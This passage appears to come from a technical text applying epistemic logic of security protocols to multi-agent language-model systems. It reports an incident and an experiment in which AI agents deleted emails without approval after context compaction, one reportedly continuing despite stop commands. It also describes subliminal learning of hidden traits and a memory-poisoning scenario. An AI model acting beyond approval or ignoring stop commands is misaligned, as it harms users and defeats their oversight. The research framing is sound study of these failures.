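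This method can represent partial knowledge that blanking erases. An agent may know that s encrypts something without knowing what, or that s encrypts a message of at most 20 characters. It may also suspect that s encodes nothing and is just a random string sent by an attacker. Halpern and colleagues point out that Cohen and Dam's definition cannot express this last possibility, because it treats everything an agent receives as a message.

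A drawback of this method is that the analyst must decide which mathematical facts each agent may doubt. Having a key should remove some of these doubts, so Halpern and colleagues assume that it does. If an agent has a ciphertext and the key to open it, then the ciphertext has the same contents in every run the agent considers possible. If it has a text and a key, it knows what the encrypted text looks like. The method also assumes that agents can reason without limit about everything else. For example, Betty would still count as knowing the deal in a version of Seven Hands that took a billion years to solve.

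Separating strings from their meanings is useful for language-model agents even without encryption, because B can be certain which characters arrived but unsure what they mean.

### What it means to see a message

BAN's operator *sees* covers several relations between an agent and a message, and the definitions above pull them apart. For Abadi and Tuttle, seeing a message is roughly possessing it in the sense of Analyzed. Halpern and colleagues add a requirement about knowledge. They translate "i sees m" as

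K_i(extract_i(m)),

where extract_i(m) means that i can get m out of the strings it has received and whatever else it has. The rules for "can get" are left open in the logic, so that analysts can describe attackers other than Dolev and Yao's.

They also call a second translation reasonable. Under it, i sees m if i has received a string y and knows that y contains x, the string that in fact encodes m. The two translations differ when an agent receives an encrypted message it cannot decrypt. Suppose B receives a pair whose first half is the string for {m}_k, but B does not have k. B can split the pair and knows that the pair contained this string. B therefore sees {m}_k under the second translation, but not under the first, because B does not know that the string is the encryption of m and so does not know that it has extracted {m}_k. Halpern and colleagues prefer the first translation because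 it helps make the message-meaning rule valid.

For an agent that only forwards messages, the second translation is enough. An agent that has to act on a message needs the first.

### Conclusions that hold unless something goes wrong

Even with these repairs, agents know very little about security. If A and B share a secret key, there is always a possible run in which an attacker has guessed it by luck. A cannot distinguish that run from the actual one, so A never knows that the key is safe. Abadi and Tuttle respond by defining belief through a set of good runs, in which the agent's starting assumptions are true. The agent believes whatever is true in all the good runs it cannot rule out, and such a belief, unlike knowledge, can be false.

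In the probabilistic version by Halpern and colleagues, agent i believes F if it knows with probability one that "if the run is good, then F" is true, and it is not certain that the run is bad. Without the second condition, an agent that discovered a break-in would believe everything, since that conditional is true for any F when the run is bad.

### Knowing what others know

After Alice's announcement in the card game, Eve does not know who has the 0. But she knows that Betty knows, because in each of the four deals Eve considers possible, Betty's cards single out Alice's hand. An agent can therefore know that another agent knows the answer to a question without knowing the answer itself.

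In key exchange the opposite often happens. Pucella describes a protocol in which Alice and Betty each contribute a nonce, and a server returns the new key k in two packages, one that only Alice can open and one that only Betty can open. An attacker, Trudy, intercepts Alice's opening message and answers in Betty's place. The server sends both packages to Alice, who opens hers and forwards the other to Betty, but Trudy intercepts it. Trudy cannot read k, so the key is still secret, but Betty does not know the exchange took place. Alice knows the key but does not know that Betty knows it, even though every check Alice made succeeded.

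To fix this, both women use the new key. Alice sends Betty a fresh nonce n and a message encrypted under k. Betty answers with {Betty, n}_k. When this answer arrives, Alice knows that Betty has the key. But Betty does not know whether it arrived, so she does not know that Alice knows. Alice could confirm receipt, but then she would not know whether her confirmation arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define a scale for such situations. For a group G and a fact φ:

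- D_G φ, distributed knowledge: someone who knew everything that the members know between them would know φ.
- S_G φ: at least one member knows φ.
- E_G φ: every member knows φ.
- E²_G φ: every member knows that every member knows φ, and so on for E³ and higher.
- C_G φ, common knowledge: E^k_G φ is true for every k.

Before anyone speaks in the card game, Alice and Betty have distributed knowledge of the whole deal, since their hands together determine Eve's card. Betty learns the deal from Alice's announcement. Betty's reply makes the deal common knowledge between them, because both hear every announcement and know the protocol.

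The levels can make a practical difference. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," which everyone could already see. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Nobody can the first time, but both muddy children can the second time. Each reasons that if they were clean, the other would have seen no mud and would have answered the first time.

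Without the father's statement, this reasoning fails. Each muddy child knows that somebody is muddy but does not know that the other one knows it. After the announcement, each knows that the other knows. If the father had secretly told each child the same thing, it would not have helped.

### Why confirmations are never enough

An announcement to a room full of people produces common knowledge because everyone hears it together and can see that everyone hears it. Messages over a network are more like private conversations. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start with no plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will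 too.

Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can never attack. Suppose some protocol guaranteed that they attack together or not at all, and consider a run in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message was delivered in this run, because without messages neither general attacks. The general who sent the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would have attacked even if the messenger had been captured. Because the protocol guarantees a joint attack, the other general would have attacked too. So there is a run in which they attack after fewer delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of run.

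An attack requires common knowledge that both are attacking, and each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when messages may fail to arrive, delivering them adds nothing to common knowledge. Exactly the same facts are common knowledge in any run as in one with the same initial states and clock readings where no message has arrived. Facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

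Guaranteed delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delivery time has no upper limit, and even a small uncertainty about timing can prevent it. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the message does not include its sending time. If the sender sends it at noon, the sender can't be sure that the receiver has it until 12:00:01. If the receiver gets it at 12:00:01, the receiver can't rule out that it was sent at that moment, and so must wait another second to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further round takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge. If delivery always took exactly one second, or if the message included its sending time and both parties shared a clock, it would be common knowledge at 12:00:01 that the message had been sent.

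### Two agents that must act together

Suppose agent A must refund an order and agent B must cancel the replacement parcel, and doing only one is worse than doing neither. If messages between them can get lost, and neither acts without hearing from the other, no exchange of confirmations can guarantee that both act or neither does. A better language model would not help, because the proof depends only on which messages might have been lost.

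*A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the generals' problem to the combination of a channel that cannot produce common knowledge and a task that requires it. A designer can change either one. Dropping the requirement that both agents act at the same moment is not enough, because Halpern and Moses show that over such a channel no protocol can guarantee even that if one party attacks, the other will eventually attack. But the designer can settle for a high probability instead of a guarantee. If A sends six copies of its message and then acts regardless, and each copy independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost, B has a one in a million chance of missing all six.

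Halpern and colleagues take a similarly practical view of two parties who want to replace a shared key. The new key can never become common knowledge over an unreliable channel, but this should not stop them from using it.

The other option is to improve the channel. If every message reaches all agents within ε seconds of one another, the agents can attain what Halpern and Moses call ε-common knowledge, which is enough for actions that must happen within ε seconds of each other. Distributed databases often work this way, and their sites hold inconsistent records for a short period. If the agents' knowledge consists entirely of the contents of one shared memory, all the levels of knowledge coincide, and whatever one agent knows is common knowledge. Two language-model agents that share a file don't quite meet this condition, because each reads the file at its own time and copies the text into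 its own stream. A may therefore not know whether B has read the latest version.

A designer can also take the decision away from the language models. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model suggests an action and a separate program, the guard, checks it against a single authoritative record of who knows what. In the paper's example, three agents each start with one secret, and two agents who call each other share all the secrets they have. The guard permits a call between a and b only if a does not yet know b's secret. After the first call, a knows it, so the guard refuses a second. The paper gives proofs about the record but does not test a working system, and the proofs do not show whether a language model will use a secret that the record lists as known to it.

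*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a method for generating each agent's program from one plan of who sends what to whom. The method guarantees that the agents never all end up waiting for one another, whatever the language models write. This guarantee is useful but weaker than a guarantee of joint action.

In experiments, language-model agents often coordinate with far less than common knowledge. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites a result from a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if everyone cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Letting the agents broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. The agents were willing to act on an unenforceable signal, and that willingness also makes it easy for a player to exploit them by signaling cooperation and then defecting.

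Agents may be able to coordinate without messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players must make matching choices without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better by choosing options that stand out, but they failed where this required numerical common sense or an understanding of cultural nuance. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which concern what messages can add. Halpern and Moses note that a group can also have common knowledge because of what its members knew when they joined, as licensed drivers do about red lights. Copies of one model share a lot of background of this kind. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.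 If A and B run on models from different companies, their designer has less reason to expect them to coordinate without communicating.

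## What information an AI agent holds at a given moment

In the model of runs and points, an agent's local state contains all the information the agent has access to. For a party to a key exchange, an analyst can write this down as a few keys and a log of messages. A language-model agent can have access to information in several ways. Suppose agent A needs Alice's spending limit before it asks B for the refund. The limit may be in the text that A's language model is processing now, in a note that A saved last week, or in a company database that A can query with a tool. If the company once published its refund policy online, the limit may also have influenced the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model continues a text.

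| Layer | Can anyone list the contents? | How long do they last? | Can the agent get them on demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in view | Yes, word for word | Until the software cuts or summarizes the text | They are already there, but the model may overlook them |
| Stored memory | Yes, file by file | Across sessions, until something deletes or overwrites them | Only if the agent searches and the search finds them |
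| What tools can fetch | No, only the tools themselves | As long as the outside source keeps them | Usually, if the call succeeds |
| Weights | No | Until the developer retrains the model or the operator replaces it | Sometimes, depending on the question and on how long the model reasons |

The text a model has in view comes closest to the local state in the older logics. Together with the weights and some random sampling, it determines what the model writes next. This text includes the model's own earlier reasoning, and losing that reasoning can hurt performance. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, deleted agents' old reasoning before the agents summarized their work. GPT-5.4's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of two other models did not fall.

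The model requests text from stored memory and from tools in the same way, and the software supplies it. Formally, though, A's files are part of A's local state, while the database is part of the environment. Under the standard definition, A therefore knows that its note says $200 even if the model never opens the note. Algorithmic knowledge is more useful here, because if A's procedure is to search the notes and read whatever turns up, A explicitly knows what the note says only when the search finds it. A does not know the limit in the database until it makes the query, because the database could contain a different limit while A's local state was the same. After the query, A knows what the database contained at that moment, but someone may have changed it since.

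### When the agent loses text

The authentication logics assume that an agent never loses what it has received. Halpern and colleagues build this assumption, called perfect recall, into the model they use to prove BAN's rules sound.

A language model can take in only so much text at once, and long tasks exceed the limit. The software then usually asks the model to summarize the work so far and replaces the old text with the summary. Developers call this compaction, and it can make an agent lose knowledge. Suppose Alice writes "Approved up to $200" in run r5 and "Approved up to $200, but check with me before paying" in run r6. A's summary in both runs is "Alice approved a refund of up to $200 for order 81," and nothing else in A's state differs. Before the compaction in r6, A knew that Alice wanted it to check with her. Afterwards A no longer knows this, because its local state is the same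 as in r5, where Alice didn't ask for this. A also doesn't know that it has forgotten a condition, because Alice set none in r5.

Something similar happened to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, whose account Willison (2026) reproduced that February. She had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent connected to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which, she wrote, "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting her emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, it carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Compaction does not explain why it carried on despite those commands, since she sent them after it had lost the original instruction.

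In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation as an experiment. They told an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary included the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of these (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Having the instruction in view clearly helps, but it does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

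Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 instructions of this kind into long conversations and tested several ways of shortening the conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived at a length of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the share fell as the length approached 100,000. A separate program that copied such instructions from the conversation and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90%.

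The stronger models that Salle and colleagues tested also lost instructions. One task was to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet for the two models that could take in the most text, scores hardly depended on how early the software compacted. These models could reread their work in files, but the rules had appeared only in the conversation. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore keep making good progress on a task after losing the limits on how to do it.

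One possible repair is to save the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where the file is. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no measurable gain in scores. Saving the file restores perfect recall in the formal sense, because the program's state again contains the full history, but what the agent explicitly knows still depends on whether the model opens the file.

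The definition of K_i still applies when an agent forgets, because it refers only to the agent's current local state. But forgetting reduces what the agent possesses. For example, an agent that sends a nonce and then loses it when its context is summarized cannot recognize the nonce in the reply.

### What training leaves in the weights

Halpern and colleagues also assume that agents have "no additional prior information beyond guesses". At the start of a run, an agent has the public keys, its own private keys, the nonces its protocol calls for and perhaps some keys or nonces it has guessed. Anything else must reach it in a message. Without this assumption, an attacker could start with a message encrypted under A and B's shared key and send it to B, who would wrongly attribute it to A.

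A pretrained model starts with much information about the world, so if agent A is built on one and states a fact, agent B cannot infer that anyone told A during the run. An analyst can list the keys that a protocol participant starts with, but no one can list all the information A started with. Asking the model questions gives an incomplete list, because models often encode facts that they fail to state.

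Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure this. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and some method that uses the model to score each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring method, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

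An external method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as its probability of producing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method may also use the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

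One example is the question of which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, and ranking answers by probability put the correct one first in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and a simple classifier that read its activations ranked all eight correctly.

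The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The internal method beat the best external one by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

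Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on other questions and made sure that it could not learn the test answers from them. This largely answers the objection that the knowledge is in the classifier and not in the model. A more serious limitation is that ranking answers is easier than finding them. When the model never produces the correct answer, the classifier can rank it first only because the experimenters added it to the list.

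Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied larger models, whose activations are not public, so they relied on questions alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked each question eight times. Let g(q) be the share of correct answers to q among those they could grade. Their two definitions are:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two questions that come with the original passage, cut off just before the answer.
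- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all of four questions without the passage. Two ask in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, each in two wordings.

The strongest of the 13 models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34%, and with reasoning they still failed on 11 or 12%. The wording of a question made no significant difference, but its direction did. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. When the reverse questions were multiple choice, models did about as well as on the forward ones, or better.

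The passage might help a model guess a fact it never stored. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and did not let the models reason during the encoding test. They found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. We would expect a smaller difference if reasoning only produced better guesses.

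The failure often occurs at the start of an answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English. A random first token made the models less accurate. Because the correct token gives away part of the answer, Sok and colleagues also compared it with wrong beginnings of the same type to which the model had given equal probability. The models continued the correct beginnings with more confidence. They could rarely use this difference to correct their own errors, because without the hint they ranked their own wrong beginning above the correct one.

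### Comparison with implicit and algorithmic knowledge

This resembles the gap between implicit knowledge (K_i) and algorithmic knowledge (X_i). With the same weights, a model can answer at once, reason first, or continue from a token that somebody supplies, and it retrieves a different set of facts with each procedure. The question of whether a model knows a fact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the procedure.

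Two differences limit the comparison. A Dolev-Yao attacker that cannot find a message answers "?", but Gemma answered "BMW". The model's procedure is therefore unsound as well as incomplete. Also, K_i applies only to true statements, while the model's weights can just as easily encode a common mistake.

Another way to separate explicit from implicit attitudes fits less well. *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) gives each agent a belief base, a set of formulas. The agent explicitly believes α, written △_i α, if α is in the base. It implicitly believes φ, written □_i φ, if φ is true in every situation that satisfies the whole base and is compatible with what the agents publicly take for granted. Every explicit belief is also implicit (△_i α → □_i α), and an agent's other implicit beliefs are those it could reach by deduction. But a model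 that fails to name Oasis has already stored the fact and needs to retrieve it, not deduce it. We also cannot write out the model's belief base.

Halpern and Pucella define secrecy by what an agent can compute, so secrecy depends on the procedure used. A model that never states a confidential figure when B asks for it may still state it when someone else supplies the first few characters. A developer who claims that the figure is safe has to say which ways of asking they have considered.

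### Data that carry more than their visible content

The symbolic definitions also give every message a fixed content. The message (412, 533, 654) contains three numbers, and an agent that has the numbers has everything in it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that does not fit this picture, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

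1. Tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train another copy of the model, the "student", on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

After training, the student names cats more often than before, although no reader could find a reference to cats in the data. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

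Thinking in terms of runs helps explain the effect. A teacher with the instruction about cats writes slightly different numbers from one without it, so the numbers are evidence about the teacher's state. Under K_i, an agent that could tell the two kinds of sequence apart would know whether the teacher had the instruction. The rules for taking messages apart do not yield this knowledge, just as they do not yield the key in Duck-Duck-Goose, because "cat" is not part of any message. Follow-up work by Schrodi and colleagues supports this explanation. They traced the effect to the tokens at which teacher and student make different predictions, and it disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training.

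Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Many developers train models with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them, and a setting called the rank controls how complex that correction can be. Nief and colleagues saw the strongest transfer at middle ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and none when they retrained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the standing instructions at the top of the text. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, one student mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the standing instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when there were none.

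This evidence does not quite show that the whole phenomenon is an artifact of LoRA, because some of the clearest results came from customers' versions of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains those. Still, the assumption of fixed content can fail. The danger is limited in the refund case because B does not retrain its model on A's messages as it reads them. It would be greater if a developer later trained B's model on A's output, because inspecting the output would not reveal every trait it could pass on.

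### Listing what the agent may claim

If nobody can list what a model has in its weights, one option is to keep a separate list of the claims the agent is entitled to make. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, September 2026) proposed such a system for statements about the agent itself, its user, and people or organizations they deal with.

He and Yu start from the observation that saving a statement does not make it better supported. Suppose someone plants a sentence in a document saying that the user likes to share data publicly, and an agent reads it. When the agent later condenses its notes, it puts the sentence in the user's profile. Months later, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

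Their system keeps a finite set of accepted claims, which anyone with permission can inspect, apart from everything the model might say. The principle behind it is

CanGenerate_m(φ) ⇏ φ ∈ Φ(h),

where m is the model, h is the current version of the store, and Φ(h) is the set of statements that its accepted claims make. That the model can produce a sentence does not put the sentence among the agent's claims. Replacing the model with a better one does not change the set either.

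Every item in the store has one of nine roles, which are separate from the role labels in the model's input. In the refund case, the nine roles might apply as follows.

| Group | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event | A's software recorded that the refund tests passed |
| Grounded | Attributed report | Alice approved the refund in an authenticated message |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation | The sum of three refunds in the record |
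| Derived | Memory interpretation | "Alice usually approves small refunds," based on her messages |
| Derived | Recorded belief | A conclusion that A has adopted as its own position |
| Unverified | Model prior | "Managers can usually approve $200," from training |
| Unverified | Unverified retrieval | A web page according to which Alice approved |
| Unverified | Probabilistic interpretation | A guess that a vague email from Alice meant yes |
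| Unverified | Hypothesis | "Alice may have approved by phone" |

An item's role never changes. When the agent draws a conclusion, the software adds it as a new item and records which items it depends on. An item that depends on an unverified item cannot be classified as an observed event or an attributed report. An authenticated message from Alice supports the claim that she reported something, but never the claim that the agent observed what she reported.

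Because the store records these dependencies, it can also detect false agreement. Two items count as independent only if both go back to recognized sources and have no source in common. Three notes that summarize the same web page therefore count as one source.

Before the agent sends a statement, a checker searches the store for a current claim that matches the statement, has enough support, and is one the recipient is allowed to see. The checker returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", and can add a warning that claims conflict, that they are out of date, or that the system is withholding something. "Unknown" means that the store does not support the statement, which may still be true.

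He and Yu wrote 24 test cases. In 19 of them, the agent should not make the statement without qualification, and in the other five the statement is properly supported. A rule that let everything through released all 19 unsafe statements, and a rule that checked only the label of an item's source released 18. The typed system released all five supported statements and none of the 19 unsafe ones without qualification. In two of the 19 cases, where claims conflicted, it sent a qualified answer.

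These results show that the program follows its own rules. The tests use no language model, and the statements arrive already in structured form. In a real agent, some component would have to find every relevant claim in free text, including implied ones, and the checker cannot stop a claim that this component misses. He and Yu acknowledge this limitation and also point out that a supported claim can be false, because the system checks where a claim came from, not whether it is true.

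### Whether an AI system can know anything

The definition of K_i uses only local states and what is true when the agent is in them, not beliefs or reasons. Stanley Rosenschein defended this way of describing machines in his 1980s theory of situated automata. On this view, a machine's state carries the information that φ if φ is true whenever the machine is in that state. If a thermostat's switch closes only below 18 degrees, the thermostat knows that the room is cold when the switch is closed, although it contains no sentence about temperature. The designer ascribes this knowledge from outside, based on how the machine's states correlate with its surroundings.

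Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on current AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They hold that a system's outputs can be justified without understanding or intention, provided the system reliably tracks the truth. They acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way people do.

Many philosophers ask for more than that. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translate five philosophical definitions into conditions on language models. One requires the model to be confident of p, to believe everything that follows from p, and to believe nothing that contradicts p. Another requires justification, which they take to mean that the model, or the way it reached p, is at least partly interpretable. The other three treat knowledge as too basic to analyze further, as belief that comes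 from aiming at the truth, or as belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions and disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something.

A model that answers questions about Oasis in only one direction fails the consistency requirement, because it does not believe everything that follows from the fact. Taken literally, this requirement also rules out human knowledge, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. K_i satisfies the part about consequences automatically, but only because it makes agents logically omniscient. Calderon and colleagues' test, which uses two directions and two wordings, is a workable compromise.

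Justification is harder to test. Fierro and colleagues list several candidates, including step-by-step reasoning, citations, and methods that trace an answer to the training data, but they consider it an open question which of these count as justification. After answering, a model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

The main weakness of ascribing knowledge from outside is that it depends on which runs we include. An engineer can state the conditions under which a thermostat works and test it in them. For A, the words "Alice approved" in its input may correlate perfectly with her approval as long as nobody plants false emails, and much less well once somebody does. B may not know which of these situations it is in. Even if we accept Rosenschein's definition, a justification can help because it gives B something to check in the particular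 case.

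## Who said it: attributing a message to a sender

When a message reaches agent B, its local state gains only a string, and B has to work out from the string who sent it. BAN's *message-meaning rule* covers the case where B shares a key with someone. For agents P and Q and a key k, the rule has two premises:

- P believes that k is a good key for P and Q.
- P sees {X}_k, and P did not encrypt it itself.

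From these, P may conclude that Q said X. In a short protocol that illustrates the rule, A and B already share k, n is a nonce, and s is a secret that A wants to give B.

1. A → B: A
2. B → A: n
3. A → B: {s, n, A}_k

The name at the end of message 3 is a *from field*, which identifies the agent that did the encrypting. B now reasons as follows.

1. B believes that k is a good key for A and B. (This is an assumption.)
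2. B sees {s, n, A}_k, because message 3 has arrived.
3. The from field contains A's name, so B did not encrypt the message.
4. B believes that A said (s, n), by the message-meaning rule.
5. B believes that A said s, because an agent that has said a pair has said both halves.

Message 1 contributes nothing, since anyone can send A's name. The nonce isn't used yet either, because line 5 doesn't specify when A said s.

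### Why the rule works

Syverson and van Oorschot, in *A Unified Cryptographic Protocol Logic*, justify the inference by tracing the ciphertext backwards. Whoever sent {s, n, A}_k to B either built it or received it from someone else, in which case the same question applies to the previous sender. Every run has a first moment, so the chain must end with an agent that sent the ciphertext without having received it. That agent built it, and only A and B encrypt with k. B puts its own name in the from field when it builds a message, and this one has A's name there, so A built it, however many other agents relayed it.

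This argument depends on who encrypts with the key rather than who knows it. Abadi and Tuttle point out that keeping k secret is only one way to ensure that nobody else encrypts with it. A server that generates k and gives it to both parties also knows k, but the rule still holds if the server never encrypts with it. Halpern and colleagues conclude that "good key" depends too much on the protocol to be a basic notion of the logic.

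The from field is necessary because B has k too. Without it, an attacker could record something B had encrypted and send it back, and B would attribute its own message to A. Protocols often prevent this without an explicit name. In the Needham-Schroeder shared-key protocol, for example, A answers B's challenge with n_B − 1 instead of n_B, so that B can tell the answer from a copy of its own message. To prove the rule sound, Halpern and colleagues require the receiver never to put another agent's name on something it encrypted, but they don't require this of the sender.

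B cannot use {s, n, A}_k to convince a third party that A said s, because B could also have made the ciphertext. A digital signature does not have this weakness, because B cannot produce A's signature.

B must also be able to recognize that a string is a message encrypted under k. Syverson and van Oorschot show what can happen otherwise, again with the shared-key protocol. In its fourth step, B sends A the message {n_B}_k, which contains nothing A has seen before. Suppose an attacker stops the third message, so that B never receives the key, and sends A a random string in place of the fourth. A decrypts the string with k, gets a meaningless number, takes it for B's nonce, subtracts one and replies. According to the BAN analysis, A may now believe that B considers k a good key, although B has not taken part. BAN assumes sufficient redundancy, which excludes this case, but the analysis won't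 show a designer that the redundancy is missing.

### What an agent has said

In BAN, an agent has said whatever it has sent as part of a message. This is clear enough when A encrypts its own words, but less clear when A forwards something. In 2017, Halpern and colleagues added a knowledge condition, under which A has said m if A sent some string y and knew when sending it that y contained the string for m.

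Suppose A has a text m and receives {m}_k′, but does not have the key k′. A forwards the encrypted message to C. A doesn't know that this message contains m, so A has not said m. An agent that forwards a message it can't decrypt is not responsible for the contents, even if it has its own copy of them.

A message encrypted twice is harder to attribute, and this case exposed an error in Abadi and Tuttle's logic. Suppose A sends B the message {{m}_k′}_k, and B has k but not k′. By Abadi and Tuttle's definitions, B sees this message and A has said {m}_k′. If B believes that k is a good key, the message-meaning rule implies that B believes A said {m}_k′. But Abadi and Tuttle define belief by blanking out whatever the agent cannot read. After B decrypts the outer layer, only a blank remains, so B cannot rule out a run in which A sent a different encrypted message and never said {m}_k′. B therefore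 does not believe that A said {m}_k′, and the rule has led from true premises to a false conclusion.

Under the faulty axiom, an agent that has k and sees {X}_k believes that it sees {X}_k. This fails if the agent can't read X. Syverson and van Oorschot reported in 1994 that the axiom was unsound, and that Abadi and Tuttle had noticed this themselves and had a corrected version. Halpern and colleagues traced the problem to nested encryption.

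Their own repair has two parts, the first of which concerns the receiver. In their logic, B sees a message only if B knows that it has extracted that message. B does not know this about {{m}_k′}_k, so the rule doesn't apply and the false conclusion doesn't follow.

The second part concerns the sender. Suppose now that B has both keys, while A has only k. A received the inner message already locked and wrapped it for B. B can open both layers, so the rule applies and implies that A said {m}_k′. Whether this is true depends on how we read the condition about A's knowledge. Write x ⊑ y for "the string x is part of y", and [{m}_k′] = x for "x is the string that encodes {m}_k′". The two readings are:

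- K_A ∃x([{m}_k′] = x ∧ x ⊑ y). A knows that y contains the encryption of m under k′.
- ∃x([{m}_k′] = x ∧ K_A(x ⊑ y)). Some string x is in fact the encryption of m under k′, and A knows that y contains x.

The first is false, because A cannot tell what the locked message is, but the second is true, because A put that string into y. Similarly, a courier can know that a particular envelope is in their bag without knowing that it contains a will. Halpern and colleagues adopt the second reading because the first would make the message-meaning rule unsound. On their definition, A has said {m}_k′ but not m. They claim only that the rule needs something like this definition, not that it is the one right meaning of "said".

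### Who has said a summarized web page?

Agents built on language models mostly forward text they can read, and Abadi and Tuttle are stricter about this case. If an agent forwards an encrypted message and has the key, it counts as having said the contents. They admit that this is "a bit harsh" on an agent that is only forwarding, so they add a mark for forwarded text. An agent that uses the mark is not responsible for the contents, provided it saw them earlier. If it marks text it has never seen, it counts as having said that text. Syverson and van Oorschot later dropped the mark from their logic because they had no use for it.

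AI agents do have a use for it. Suppose A reads on a web page that refunds on order 81 are approved, and reports this to B. It could do so in several ways:

- A copies the sentence and marks it as forwarded. A has not said that refunds are approved. The website has, although B has only A's word for this.
- A writes, "According to this page, refunds on order 81 are approved." A has made a statement about the page, which may be true even if nobody approved anything.
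- A writes, "Refunds on order 81 are approved." A has said so itself.

A summary often takes the last form. If A has also changed the wording, the website has not said A's sentence in the formal sense, because the sentence was not part of anything it sent. Syverson and van Oorschot come closer to ordinary usage by also counting what an agent meant to imply by its message as something it said. With that clause, we could attribute the content of a faithful paraphrase to the website. But the analyst then has to decide what the website's author meant, and the logic has no rule for deciding that.

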